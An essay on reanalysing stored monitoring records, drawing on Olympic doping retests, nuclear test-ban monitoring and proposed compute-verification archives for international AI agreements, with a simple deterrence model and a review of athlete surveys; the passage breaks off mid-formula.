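# Reanalysing stored monitoring data: later detection, deterrence and AI agreements

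## What monitoring archives hold and why a later look can find more

A monitoring archive is a store of records or physical samples that an inspecting body keeps so that it can examine them again. On 12 August 2016, during the Rio Olympics, officials took a sample from the Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov, and the laboratory reported it negative. In January 2026 the International Testing Agency (2026), which runs anti-doping programmes for the International Olympic Committee, announced that new analyses had found anabolic steroids in seven stored Rio samples, including Daurov's. A sports court confirmed his violation that September, subject to appeal (International Testing Agency, *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov*, 2026).

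The reasoning behind such programmes is that someone who breaks a rule chooses how to hide it once, at the time, based on the tests that exist or that he can guess at. The verifier, the party that checks compliance, can reanalyse the same record with a better instrument in five years and again in ten. The evader therefore has to beat the first analysis and every later one until the retention period ends, without having seen any of the later methods.

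Let p₁ be the chance that the first look finds the violation, p₂ the chance that the second look finds it if the first missed it, and so on. The evader escapes with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If every look had a 10% chance, five looks would catch the evader 41% of the time. But running the same test on the same record usually gives the same answer, so p₂ is close to zero unless something has changed in between. Each extra look also adds another chance of a false alarm. At 1% per look, an innocent party has nearly a 5% chance of at least one false alarm in five looks. The value of later looks therefore depends on what changes between them and on whether the violation left a trace in the record. Whether late detection deters anyone depends on further conditions.

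### What each kind of archive keeps

Physical samples come closest to preserving what was monitored. A chemist can measure a property of an old urine sample that nobody had thought of measuring when the athlete gave it. But the sample won't contain a drug that had already cleared the athlete's body. Samples also spoil, and testing uses them up, which is one reason sport divides each into an A and a B portion. Other samples decay too quickly to keep. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear explosions release, has a half-life of just over five days, so less than a thousandth remains after two months. Anyone revisiting a xenon sample years later has to use the measurements that the monitoring station made while the gas was fresh.

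Those measurements count as raw sensor signals. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the largest system of this sort, a network of about 300 stations that detect waves and airborne particles from nuclear tests. States built this network, the International Monitoring System, for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force. A seismic station records the movement of the ground many times a second. Reanalysis depends on keeping this full record as well as the list of events that software picked out of it, because a list of past conclusions leaves very little to reanalyse. Even the full record covers only one spot, and it cannot show vibrations faster than half the instrument's sampling rate.

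Satellite images have a different advantage in that they record a whole scene, including things nobody cared about that day, so an analyst can later use them to answer a new question. Baker notes that the first treaties limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons relied largely on satellite images for verification. Ordinary photographs don't show what was under a roof or cloud, what happened between satellite passes, or most detail smaller than a pixel.

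A computer log contains only what a programmer decided in advance that the software should record, such as the time, the account and the command. Everything else is lost as the machine runs. Within those limits, logs can be strong evidence. For example, the International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* (November 2026) reports that the Anti-Doping Division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport sanctioned four Russian rowers on the basis of investigations and data from a laboratory information management system, the database in which a testing laboratory tracks its samples and results.

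A commitment takes much less space to store. It is a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of a record. The inspected party hands over the hash now and keeps the record. If anyone changes a single character of the record, the hash no longer matches. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long however large the record is, so the verifier can't search it for traces. The verifier can only use it to confirm, years later, that the record the inspected party produces is the original. If the inspected party has deleted the record, the verifier learns that it is missing but not what it contained.

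### What changes between the first look and a later one

A later test can find more because the method has become more sensitive. The International Testing Agency attributed most of the seven Rio findings mainly to technical advances, including better detection of newly identified steroid metabolites, the products into which the body breaks a drug down. A laboratory may have lowered its detection threshold, the smallest amount its method reliably finds, for a substance it already knew to look for. It may also have a new target, because chemists have learned that a steroid leaves behind a product nobody had been testing for.

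Either gain disappears once the first analysis is as good as a later one would be. According to the International Testing Agency (2023), most of the positive retests from London 2012 came from a steroid detection method that laboratories introduced after those Games. The Rio laboratory already had that method in 2016, so using it again on the Rio samples could not provide the same benefit. An archive yields more the further methods have advanced since collection, but that advance is hard for both the monitor and the evader to predict.

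A verifier can also acquire a new reference signal, a known example to compare with older recordings. In template matching, which seismologists call waveform cross-correlation, an analyst slides the recording of a known event along an older recording in tiny steps and computes how closely the two shapes agree at each step. Random noise seldom resembles a long and complicated shape, so a match can stand out even where the signal is too weak to show as a rise in energy. The known event may happen after the violation. If a state gets away with a small underground test and years later sets off a larger one close by, an analyst can use the recording of the larger test as a template to find the small one. An evader planning a single test would be unlikely to think of guarding against this.

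Tips narrow the search without improving the instrument or the comparison. The agency's 2023 account lists new information from investigations, alongside scientific breakthroughs, as a ground for retesting, and its staff chose which Rio samples to retest partly on intelligence about athletes and countries. Nuclear inspectors have long used tips too. Baker describes national intelligence agencies volunteering tips about secret facilities, which the inspectors combine with their own limited information before investigating a site.

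Knowing when to look saves labour and also makes weaker signals detectable. Suppose an analyst searches a year of recordings second by second, the noise in each second is independent and follows a bell curve, and he accepts one expected false alarm in the whole search. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so he has to ignore anything below roughly 5.4 standard deviations. If an informant names the hour, he has only 3,600 seconds to search and the threshold drops to about 3.5, which lets him count a signal about a third weaker. Real noise fits these assumptions less neatly, and the tip has to come from outside the record. If the analyst scans the whole year, picks the most suspicious hour and then applies the lower threshold to it, he will almost certainly get a false alarm even if the recordings contain only noise.

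Finally, computation gets cheaper. The work of template matching is proportional to the number of templates, the number of stations and the length of the recordings. Comparing a thousand templates with twenty years of recordings from a hundred stations takes two million station-years of comparison. An agency that could once search only the last few months with a few templates can later search the whole archive with all of them. A full search finds violations that nobody suspected, but it has the opposite effect to a tip, because more comparisons produce more accidental matches and each detection therefore needs a stronger signal.

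### The ceiling

If a record would have been the same with or without a violation, no later analysis of that record alone can show whether one took place. The data-processing inequality from information theory states this limit exactly as I(V;A) ≤ I(V;R). Here V is whether a violation took place, R is the record, A is the result of any analysis that uses only R, and I(X;Y) measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Analysis can extract some or all of the information the record holds about the violation, but it cannot add to it. Templates and tips bring in knowledge from elsewhere, so the limit then applies to the record and that knowledge together.

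Monitoring archives often hold much more information than the first analysis found. A recording still contains signals weaker than the surrounding noise, and a stored sample still contains metabolites that nobody looked for. But an archive can only lose information over time, as samples decay and owners delete files. What it can hold in the first place depends on where people put the sensors, how often they take readings and which fields they log, and they make these choices before they know what the later question will be.

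An evader who expects stored data to be reanalysed will therefore put less effort into disguising traces and more into leaving none, by avoiding the sensors, waiting for the drug to clear, or switching off the log or corrupting it as the machine writes it. The history of nuclear inspection suggests that activity missing from the records is the main weak point. Baker recounts that the international inspection system, especially before the 1990s, concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although every undeclared programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Better analysis of the accounts from declared sites would probably not have helped much, because the forbidden work was happening elsewhere.

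Baker also finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures. Violations that nobody noticed would not be counted, and reanalysing old records is one of the few ways to check for them, at least for those that the sensors were in a position to catch.

### Monitoring under an AI agreement

Most proposals for monitoring AI development begin with hardware. Developers produce a modern AI model in a training run, in which computers process a very large amount of data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The biggest runs need thousands of specialised chips, usually housed in data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count computing as "large-scale" if it would occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. They prefer to track chips because chips are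 fairly specialised and take up a lot of space, whereas datasets and algorithms take up little and electricity has many other uses.

Baker and colleagues call the party whose compliance is in question the prover, a term from computer security. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a government body or a third party. The verifier must check that the prover's declared computing was what the prover claimed, and that the prover did no undeclared computing, whether on known chips or in a hidden data centre. An archive helps mainly with known chips. For a hidden data centre, the verifier has no logs to reread and must rely on satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence.

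For known chips, the proposed records include logs that the chips generate, copies of the data passing between chips (collected by a device called a network tap), and measurements of power use. A training transcript is a fuller record. It contains a run's data, code and settings, along with its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at particular moments), so that somebody else can check the run or repeat part of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, comes close to explicitly proposing an archive. Its *Summary* of a longer report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart suggests that data centres log chip activity "for later auditing" and that verifiers rerun a fraction of the work on hardware that both sides trust.

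Later reanalysis could matter most when a verifier initially checks only a fraction of the records. A verifier that reruns a random 1% of segments has only about a 10% chance of catching a violation confined to ten of them. If it has secured the records of the other 99%, it can return to them when computing is cheaper or when an informant says which month to look at. Keeping the data that a model reads and writes seems affordable. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing it for one month costs around 0.01% as much as processing it. Extending their estimate to ten years at constant prices gives roughly 2%, which is no longer trivial but hardly prohibitive. Secrecy is likely to be the harder problem, because the same records can expose a developer's code, weights and users.

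Late detection has not been central to this work. Baker and colleagues scored each mechanism on its chance of catching a violation quickly, along with false alarms, confidentiality, security, set-up time and cost, but not on its chance of catching one years afterwards. They also warn that violators will probably be able to evade the technical methods until research advances substantially, and that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of them. Sixteen months later, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, still describe mechanisms of varying maturity that need more research and testing.

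These ideas are still proposals, and no agreement limiting AI development, with or without an archive, is known to be in force. The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational in mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later that month, the two presidents agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither government explained how that would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

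## When the prospect of later detection deters

Someone deciding whether to break a rule weighs the gain against the risk of punishment, and an archive adds to that risk. But most people worry less about a punishment that may come in eight years than about one that may come next week, and after eight years it may no longer be possible to punish them. A simple model helps to separate these effects.

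### A simple model

The violator gains B from the violation and incurs a penalty S if caught, with both measured in the same units. The first analysis finds the violation with probability p. If it doesn't, reanalysis finds it with probability h in each later year until the retention period of T years runs out. The violator discounts a loss one year away to d times its size, a loss two years away to d² times its size, and so on, where d lies between 0 and 1. He incurs the penalty at most once.

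The chance that the verifier ever catches him is

C = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − h)^T

and the weight he gives the penalty when he makes his decision is

W = p + (1 − p) × [h·d + h(1 − h)·d² + … + h(1 − h)^(T−1)·d^T].

Each term in the square brackets is the chance that reanalysis first succeeds in a given year, multiplied by the discount for that year. If the violator cares only about his expected gain and loss, he complies when W × S is larger than B.

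Suppose p is 10%, h is 5% and T is ten years. Then C is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95^10, or about 46%. If d is 0.9, W is about 32%. A penalty of a little over three times the gain is then enough to deter him, whereas without the archive it would have to exceed ten times the gain. These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any real monitoring system.

These figures also hold only if every violation left a trace that a later analysis could find. If only half of the missed violations left one, the chance of ever catching the violator falls to about 28%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

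| Case | Chance of ever catching the violator | Weight he gives the penalty | Smallest penalty that deters, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analysis only | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Ten-year archive | 46% | 32% | 3.1 |
| Only half of missed violations left a trace | 28% | 21% | 4.8 |
| Twenty-year archive | 68% | 37% | 2.7 |
| Violator ignores everything after year four | 46% | 23% | 4.3 |
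| Violator halves the weight of each further year | 46% | 14% | 7.0 |

Doubling the retention period raises the chance of catching the violator by 22 percentage points, but it raises the weight he gives the penalty by only five points, because a penalty in the extra years matters little to him. Keeping the record forever would bring that weight to about 38%. So a verifier who mainly wants to establish what happened has good reason to keep records for a very long time, while one who mainly wants to deter violations gets most of the benefit in the first decade.

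Deterrence depends on the violator's own estimate of h, which may be far from the true value. A laboratory with an excellent new method that nobody has heard of will catch people without having deterred them. A few well-publicised findings in old samples can also deter people by making later detection seem more likely than it is. Real improvements also tend to arrive in jumps, whereas the model gives every year the same chance.

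The model also treats one violation at a time, so it misses how deterrence weakens after the first. A violator whose first offence is already in the archive can't remove it by stopping. If he commits a second, and the chances of catching the two are independent, his overall chance of getting caught rises from 46% to 71%, an increase of 25 points compared with 46 for the first offence. If the penalty is the same for any number of offences, the risk of detection deters him less from the second than from the first. Penalties that grow with each offence would help, and so might a reduced penalty for those who come forward. Sport has tried reduced penalties. Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues (2018), in *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime*, note that the anti-doping code allows shorter sanctions, or none, for athletes who give substantial help in uncovering violations.

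### Four conditions for deterrence

Later detection deters only if the violator can still be punished when the violation is found. By then an athlete may have retired, so a ban would not affect him. A company may have dissolved, or a minister may have left office. A limitation period also rules out punishment once it ends, even if the violation is proven. If violations cannot be punished after four years, storing the data for another six leads to more detections without adding to deterrence.

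It also helps if the verifier can take the gain back, or if the violator has not yet benefited from it. If r is the share of the gain that the violator loses on detection, he complies when W × (S + rB) is larger than B, which means that S must exceed (1/W − r) times B. With the ten-year archive, full recovery lowers the required penalty from 3.1 to 2.1 times the gain. A large enough penalty can deter even when nobody can recover the gain, but penalties usually have an upper limit, so recovery matters. A medal is easy to reassign, but the doper has already enjoyed the medal ceremony and the attention that follows a major victory. *The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (2025), which describes a computer simulation of stored samples, cites athletes' complaints that nobody can fully restore these to the athletes who missed them.

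Later detection deters only a violator who cares about the later years. Someone who is desperate, or who expects to be gone soon, may not. The same 2025 paper notes that athletes near the end of their careers perceive less risk in a long ban than those at the beginning. In the table, a violator who gives each year half the weight of the one before gives the penalty a weight of 14%, only four percentage points more than with no archive.

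Finally, the violator must not be able to destroy the record with little or no penalty. If he can delete it without consequence, W falls back to 10%. A rule that punishes missing records can prevent this if the penalty is large enough. In the model, once the first analysis has missed the violation, the expected discounted penalty from leaving the record in place is about a quarter of S, so a violator who would certainly lose more than that by deleting it will leave it alone. But honest parties lose files too, and a penalty that large for every missing record would punish a disk failure as if it were probably a cover-up. Keeping a second copy outside the violator's control avoids this problem, provided he agrees to it.

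### Iklé's objection

Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that arms controllers were paying far too much attention to detection. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), his study for the RAND Corporation, examined the possibility that the risk of detection would not deter a violator unless he also feared consequences that outweighed his gains. Iklé developed the point in "After Detection—What?", a *Foreign Affairs* article of January 1961 written mainly with a nuclear test ban in mind. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, sets out the argument and asks how well it has aged.

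Iklé expected the reaction to a violation to be weak for several reasons. People around the world would soon forget it. The injured country may value other policies more than answering a violation that is already complete. Economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would be hard to keep up. International organisations could help sustain the will to punish, but a violator could exploit their weaknesses.

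Iklé divided the military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures, such as resuming one's own tests, would bring back the situation before the agreement. Punitive measures would go further, with higher military spending and an end to restraint, so that the violator might end up worse off than if he had never cheated. Iklé doubted that restorative measures could deter much, because the cheat would reason "heads you lose, tails we're even".

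The model gives the same result. If the only consequence of detection is that the violator loses his gain, S is zero and r is one. He then complies only if W × B is larger than B, which is impossible while W is below 100%. Cheating therefore has a positive expected value, however good the archive is. Deterrence requires the violator to lose more than his gain, and Iklé warned that the injured side would have to make sacrifices to impose that loss, paying more for defence and risking a faster arms race.

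Delay makes most of these difficulties worse. The victim's anger will have cooled, and the countries that signed the agreement may have new governments that want good relations with the violator. Suppose the penalty others are willing to impose shrinks by 10% a year, on top of the violator's own discounting. He then gives the original penalty a weight of about 25% instead of 32%, so the penalty threatened at the start has to be about four times the gain to deter him.

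Roberts thought some of Iklé's pessimism was out of date by 2001. States had built treaty bodies for investigating complaints, and the UN Security Council had become a place to take serious cases. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions had played an important part in moving North Korea towards the decisions Washington wanted during the 1990s nuclear crisis. But Roberts also found that states with no direct stake in a violation did little about it. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. States will probably have trouble building a coalition to respond to a violation that happened ten years ago and has not visibly hurt most members since.

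### The standard of timely detection

A related objection comes from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material, aims for timely detection, which means discovering that a state has diverted roughly enough material for a bomb before the state could turn it into a weapon. The traditional goal is to detect diversion within about one month for separated plutonium and about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. The agency's standard agreement with states ties deterrence to the risk of early detection. Under the timely detection standard, discovering in 2036 that a state diverted plutonium in 2026 is a failure.

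Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies a similar standard to AI. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. He writes that if the verifier discovers a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery "provides information, not a warning". He therefore wants checks during training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and consequences agreed beforehand.

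Both objections are right that a late finding can't prevent a violation that has already happened. But deterrence works earlier, when the violator is deciding whether to go ahead, and it depends on the loss he expects. The prospect of a murder investigation may discourage murderers, even though the investigation always begins after the irreversible harm. The prospect of late detection can likewise deter an irreversible violation, provided the later loss is large and the violator believes it will come.

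The reply fails when the violation itself protects the violator from punishment. A state that has secretly built nuclear weapons may be much harder to coerce than before. A large and lasting enough lead in AI might give the same protection, which is one reason the timing of detection may matter more in AI than in sport. Lesser violations, such as a single secret test or a training run somewhat above a limit, probably leave the violator open to punishment. An archive seems best suited to deterring these, along with the early steps of a larger programme that would take years to produce an advantage.

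The two approaches can also support each other. An evader can try to stay just below the threshold that inspectors use to detect violations within a month, but if the inspectors keep the data, the evader is gambling on how quickly detection methods will improve.

### False alarms weaken deterrence

The risk of a false alarm accumulates too. If 20 independent searches each have a 1% chance of falsely flagging an innocent party, that party has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99^20) of being flagged at least once.

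The consequences depend on how common violations are. If 20 of 1,000 stored records that all passed the first analysis conceal a violation, searching each record 20 times eventually finds eight of the 20 violations. It also raises false alarms on about 178 of the other 980 records, so only about 4% of the parties under suspicion are guilty.

A verifier who punished on these alarms would also deter less, because a party that complies would still risk punishment and so have less to lose by cheating. If F is the discounted weight of punishment for a party that complies, the condition for deterrence becomes (W − F) × S > B. With the 20 searches spread evenly over ten years, F is about 11%, and the smallest penalty that deters rises from 3.1 to 4.7 times the gain.

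The simplest remedy is for the analyst to write down, before looking at the data, how many searches he will run and what result will count as a finding. To hold the overall chance of a false alarm near 1% over 20 searches, he can require each result to meet a standard that noise would meet only 0.05% of the time. He will miss some weak but genuine signals as a result. If he chooses the criteria after seeing the data, the stated error rate means very little.

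Independent confirmation usually takes fewer resources. Suppose a second method, with unrelated sources of error, re-examines every alarm and confirms 1% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones. About two of the 178 false alarms and about seven of the eight genuine findings would remain, so roughly 80% of the remaining suspects would be guilty. This calculation doesn't hold if the two methods share a flaw. Two laboratories that use the same contaminated reagent, or two programs that rely on the same mistaken clock, can agree on a wrong result.

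Sport uses the B sample for this purpose. An athlete whose A sample tests positive can ask for the B sample to be analysed to confirm or refute the result. That guards against a mix-up or an error in the laboratory, but not against a contaminated food supplement, which would leave the same substance in both bottles. A verifier can do something similar with data by searching the recordings from one set of sensors and leaving those from another set untouched until there is a specific claim to test.

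Confirmation also matters because other people have to believe the finding before they will punish anyone. Iklé wanted evidence that the public would see as authoritative and impartial. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed in the 1980s to persuade its allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons, the so-called "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Many of them concluded that they couldn't trust American evidence, and Roberts thinks this distrust was still hampering coalitions against other violators in 2001. He adds that allies may find it convenient to dispute the evidence, since accepting it would oblige them to act. They would have many grounds for disputing a ten-year-old record that has passed through several hands.

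### Formal models of stored samples

Game theorists use inspection games to study monitoring. In these games, an inspector decides whether to check and the other player decides whether to cheat, each anticipating the other's choice. Economists have extended these games to doping, and some extensions include delayed detection.

*The Role of Ex Post Audits in Doping Enforcement* (Goetsch and Salzmann, 2018) models an anti-doping agency that can store samples and retest them later. In the model, storage reduces how much the athlete dopes, and a certain mix of storage and retesting minimises doping. Above a certain budget, however, the agency starts to act inefficiently, and the athlete's incentive to dope may even rise, depending on the agency's goal. For example, an agency that wanted to announce as many positive tests as possible might choose differently from one that wanted to minimise doping.

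In their sequel, *The Impact of Contest Dynamics on Ex Post Doping Audits* (2019), Goetsch and Salzmann add a rival athlete. The size of the prize and how evenly the two athletes are matched affect how much they dope, but the storage and retesting strategy that minimises doping doesn't depend on either. If that held more widely, a verifier could set a sensible retention policy without knowing exactly how much each party stood to gain. However, the result comes from a stylised contest between two athletes, so it is only weak evidence about other settings.

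These models assume that the inspector wants to find cheats. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2014) add paying customers to the inspection game as a third player. The customers undermine the organiser's incentive to inspect, so doping is common in equilibrium. Openness about the tests is necessary but not sufficient to escape this outcome. The problem may be worse for an archive, because an organisation that finds an old violation also exposes its own earlier failure, and it can avoid this by not retesting the samples. If athletes expect it to do so, their estimate of h will be close to zero, however capable the laboratory is.

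The 2025 simulation is the most detailed attempt to quantify the effect of storing samples. The World Anti-Doping Agency, which writes the anti-doping code, funded the research. The simulation models a sport in which athletes compete for money, decide whether to dope, and learn from earlier rounds. Of these athletes, 40% are calculating, 30% are easily influenced by their peers, 20% are morally opposed to doping and 10% are liable to dope by mistake. At each event the laboratory tests the top three finishers and seven others at random. The first test catches a doped athlete 20% of the time, and the method used on stored samples improves until it catches 40% after eight periods. The researchers varied the number of samples the agency stores and retests from two to ten, and the storage time from two to eight periods, across 20,000 runs.

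Doping fell as storage time and the number of retests rose, and it fell most when both rose together. Longer storage reduced doping more than extra retests did, but extra retests were better at catching dopers. Both had diminishing returns, as in the simple model. But the effects on behaviour look small. In the published equation, extending storage from two periods to eight lowers the share of dopers by about 0.9 percentage points, and retesting ten samples instead of two lowers it by about 0.7. Together, the two variables account for 9.5% of the variation between runs. The absolute figures may be unreliable, because the same equation gives a doping rate of about 43% at the settings for which the baseline simulation produced 26%.

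The paper interprets the result as a sign that the greater certainty of punishment outweighs its slowness. This is true of the simulated athletes, who follow rules the researchers wrote. We don't know whether real athletes behave the same way, and the paper warns against treating its results as empirical evidence.

### What athletes report about later detection

Deterrence theory holds that punishment deters better when it is more certain, more severe and sooner after the offence, a property criminologists call celerity. Storing monitoring data for longer makes punishment more certain, because detection methods have more time to improve, but it also delays the punishment. Some people could conceivably find delayed punishment worse, because they would spend ten years worrying.

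The closest anyone has come to measuring this trade-off in sport is a 2012 choice experiment by Huybers and Mazanov. They described an athlete called Kim who was considering a banned drug, and gave participants eight pairs of situations. The situations differed in many respects at once, including the chances of detection at the event and in the future. For each pair, participants chose the situation in which Kim was more likely to dope. According to Westmattelmann and colleagues, the prospect of detection in follow-up tests deterred only half as much as the risk of detection soon after the sample was taken.

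With the simple model's other inputs unchanged, a discount factor of about 0.86 would halve the weight of late detection relative to prompt detection. This implies slightly more impatience than the 0.9 in the example. The comparison is loose because the participants were choosing between sets of circumstances for an imaginary person, but it suggests that a later risk still matters, though less than an immediate one.

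In *Effects of situational costs and benefits on projected doping likelihood*, Ring, Kavussanu and colleagues (2018) simplified the method. They asked 210 athletes in Britain about a hypothetical athlete called Jo, who played their sport at their level and was seriously considering a banned substance. The participants rated, from one to seven, how likely Jo was to dope in each of 23 situations, each with a single circumstance. They rated doping as less likely when tests on stored samples had a high chance of catching Jo later than when that chance was low. They gave the lowest ratings when the drug raised the risk of death, and the highest when there was a lot of money to win.

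Asking athletes about Jo gets around their reluctance to admit their own temptations, but it assumes that people project their own thinking onto someone similar. Every participant also saw both the high-risk and the low-risk version, so they could easily guess which one was supposed to discourage Jo. Most had never competed above county or regional level, so few would have had a sample stored from an Olympics. The experiment varied the chance of later detection, but not whether anyone stored samples or how long punishment took.

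Westmattelmann and colleagues surveyed people with more at stake: 146 elite German athletes, 42 in cycling and 104 in track and field. In 2015 and 2016, the athletes rated anti-doping measures from one (not effective) to five (very effective). More follow-up tests on stored samples averaged 3.73, fourth among the 12 measures that both groups rated. Better diagnostics came first with 4.29 and longer bans second with 4.01. The order in the middle of the ranking means little, because the scores were close (3.75 for an anti-doping law, 3.71 for indirect detection methods and 3.63 for more frequent testing) and individual answers varied by about one point or more around each average. The athletes were also judging whether more retesting would be effective in general, not reporting that it had changed their own behaviour.

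Larger surveys have asked about testing without asking separately about stored samples. Dunn, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Attitudes toward, knowledge of, and prevalence of illicit substance use*, surveyed 974 elite Australian athletes, and three-quarters agreed that testing is an effective deterrent. In *To dope or not to dope*, 645 elite athletes from 40 sports considered what would affect their own hypothetical decision. The strongest deterrents were legal and social sanctions, side effects and moral objections, while a low risk of getting caught was among the main incentives to dope. If athletes fear social disgrace, late detection may deter them more than a calculation based on bans would suggest, because retired athletes can still be disgraced.

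Interviews with athletes who had doped are less encouraging. Westmattelmann and colleagues cite interviews in which these athletes did not regard existing detection efforts as a credible threat. This is partly a selection effect, since athletes who did find the threat credible presumably never doped and so were not interviewed. Surveys of athletes in general have the opposite weakness, because most respondents might have stayed clean even without testing.

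Anti-doping bodies are more confident that storing samples deters doping than the evidence warrants. The International Testing Agency (ITA) calls long-term storage one of the most impactful strategies for protecting clean athletes and deterring doping. The United States Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) says that ten years of storage helps to deter doping. Neither statement includes data on whether athletes doped less as a result.

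No study so far isolates the effect of storage on behaviour. The 2025 simulation paper says that no long-term dataset connects particular retention policies with later violations. Such a dataset would be hard to assemble because the International Olympic Committee began storing all its Olympic samples in 2004, so researchers can't compare athletes whose samples were kept with similar athletes at the same Games whose samples were thrown away. Researchers also don't know the true rate of doping. Estimates from questionnaires range from zero to about two-thirds of athletes, depending on the group and the method. A fall in positive tests could mean that storage had deterred athletes or that they had found drugs the laboratory couldn't detect.

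Sports federations could learn more by experiment. A federation might store samples from a random half of its athletes for ten years and samples from the rest for two, tell each athlete which group they were in, and compare the two groups' later violations. The experiment would need many athletes and many years, and the federation would have to accept weaker protection for one group. In a simpler study, it could tell athletes different things about the chance of retesting and then measure what they believed. Even that would show whether storage affects athletes' estimates of their chance of being caught, on which deterrence depends.

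### From athletes to states

An athlete who decides to dope also receives most of the benefit and suffers the ban. In a state, these roles can belong to different people. A leader who approves a violation may expect to leave office in four years, so a discovery in year eight would embarrass his successor and perhaps bring sanctions on a population that knew nothing about it. The table's row for a violator who ignores everything after year four gives some idea of how much this matters. Some governments do plan decades ahead, and some leaders care about their place in history, so states aren't necessarily more short-sighted than athletes, but their time horizons are much harder to infer from a questionnaire.

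Enforcement differs even more. A federation can ban an athlete and reassign his medal under rules he accepted in order to compete, but nobody has comparable authority over a powerful state. The state's penalty depends on what other governments will do at the time, and a state that expects to negotiate its way out of a penalty will use a small value of S, however certain detection is. The athlete surveys don't test the effect of this uncertainty, because everyone involved knows that a proven violation normally leads to a ban.

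The studies of athletes support the general claim that people asked to imagine a risk of later detection treat it as a deterrent, though a weaker one than prompt detection. The finding that later detection has half the effect of prompt detection gives no reason to expect the same proportion in a defence ministry or the management of an AI company.

The prospect of later detection may matter more to the people such an organisation needs. A state can't run a secret weapons programme or a large secret training run without engineers, managers and suppliers, and many of them will still have careers to protect in ten years. If an agreement or national law exposes them personally to punishment when an old record reveals what they did, some may refuse to take part, or may report the violation before a reanalysis reveals it.

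## Olympic retests and the Moscow laboratory records

Olympic retests have exposed well over a hundred violations that the original tests missed. At a Moscow laboratory, however, staff destroyed stored samples, and someone later edited the laboratory's database before handing it to investigators. The investigators could show what had changed because a whistleblower had given them an older copy.

### From the bottle to the ruling

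An athlete provides urine in front of an official and divides it between the A and B bottles, which carry a code number but no name. The laboratory opens the A bottle and tests the urine. If it finds nothing, it reports a negative result and freezes the remaining urine along with the sealed B bottle. ITA (2022) describes a central storage facility for these samples and a fund of up to $5 million from the International Olympic Committee (IOC), which also pays to store samples from the months before a Games. Those earlier samples may be more useful, since a careful doper stops taking a drug in time to pass the expected tests at the Games.

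Staff then choose which samples to retest. For London 2012 they considered the risk of doping in particular sports and countries, findings from investigations, and the biological condition of the urine, according to ITA's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012*. For Rio 2016 a group of outside experts compared what laboratories could do in 2016 with what they can do now. ITA (2023) planned the Rio work in two phases. The first covered athletes who were still competing and was due to finish before the 2024 Paris Games, so it could still keep a doper out of those Games. The second was to follow in 2025.

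The laboratory applies the newer methods to what remains in the A bottle. If too little remains, the rules allow it to divide the B sample, test one part and reseal the other in front of a witness. If the result is positive, the case goes ahead unless the athlete requests a confirmation analysis and it fails to confirm the result. Inside the Games reported that 31 athletes initially had positive samples in the first wave of Beijing retests in 2016, but the B samples on two tests came back negative. A mismatch may mean that the laboratory made an error, or that the drug was so close to the detection threshold that it showed up in only one bottle.

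Finally, the Anti-Doping Division of the Court of Arbitration for Sport decides whether the athlete broke the rules. The weightlifter Alexandru Spac gave two samples in Rio, on 27 July and 10 August 2016, and the division ruled against him on 28 May 2025. It disqualified his fifth place and left any further penalty to the weightlifting federation, according to ITA (2025). Some athletes settle. The Greek track cyclist Christos Volikákis tested positive when his Rio sample was retested, as ITA (2024) announced eight years after he gave it. He accepted a three-year ban that runs to March 2027, according to the UCI, cycling's world governing body.

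### Why an old sample turns positive

Most of the drugs found in retests are decades old. Metandienone, which athletes call danabol, went on sale in 1960. Its chemistry makes it both attractive to athletes and detectable. When someone swallows ordinary testosterone, the liver destroys most of it before it reaches the muscles, by oxidising an oxygen-and-hydrogen group on the molecule. *New Insights into the Metabolism of Methyltestosterone and Metandienone* explains that metandienone has an extra methyl group (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) at the same position, which physically hinders this oxidation. Stanozolol has the same addition, as does dehydrochloromethyltestosterone, better known as Oral Turinabol, the main drug in East Germany's state doping programme.

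The liver still breaks these drugs down, but by other routes, into molecules that the human body does not make naturally. A chemist who finds even a faint trace of one therefore knows that the athlete took in the drug or something contaminated with it.

A single drug produces many metabolites, which leave the body at different speeds. The most abundant one might seem the obvious target. But *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine. Part 2* notes that the best markers are generally those that the body excretes for the longest time, even if it excretes less of them. If a metabolite starts at concentration C and halves every h days, and the laboratory can detect anything above L, the detection window is

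t = h × log₂(C/L).

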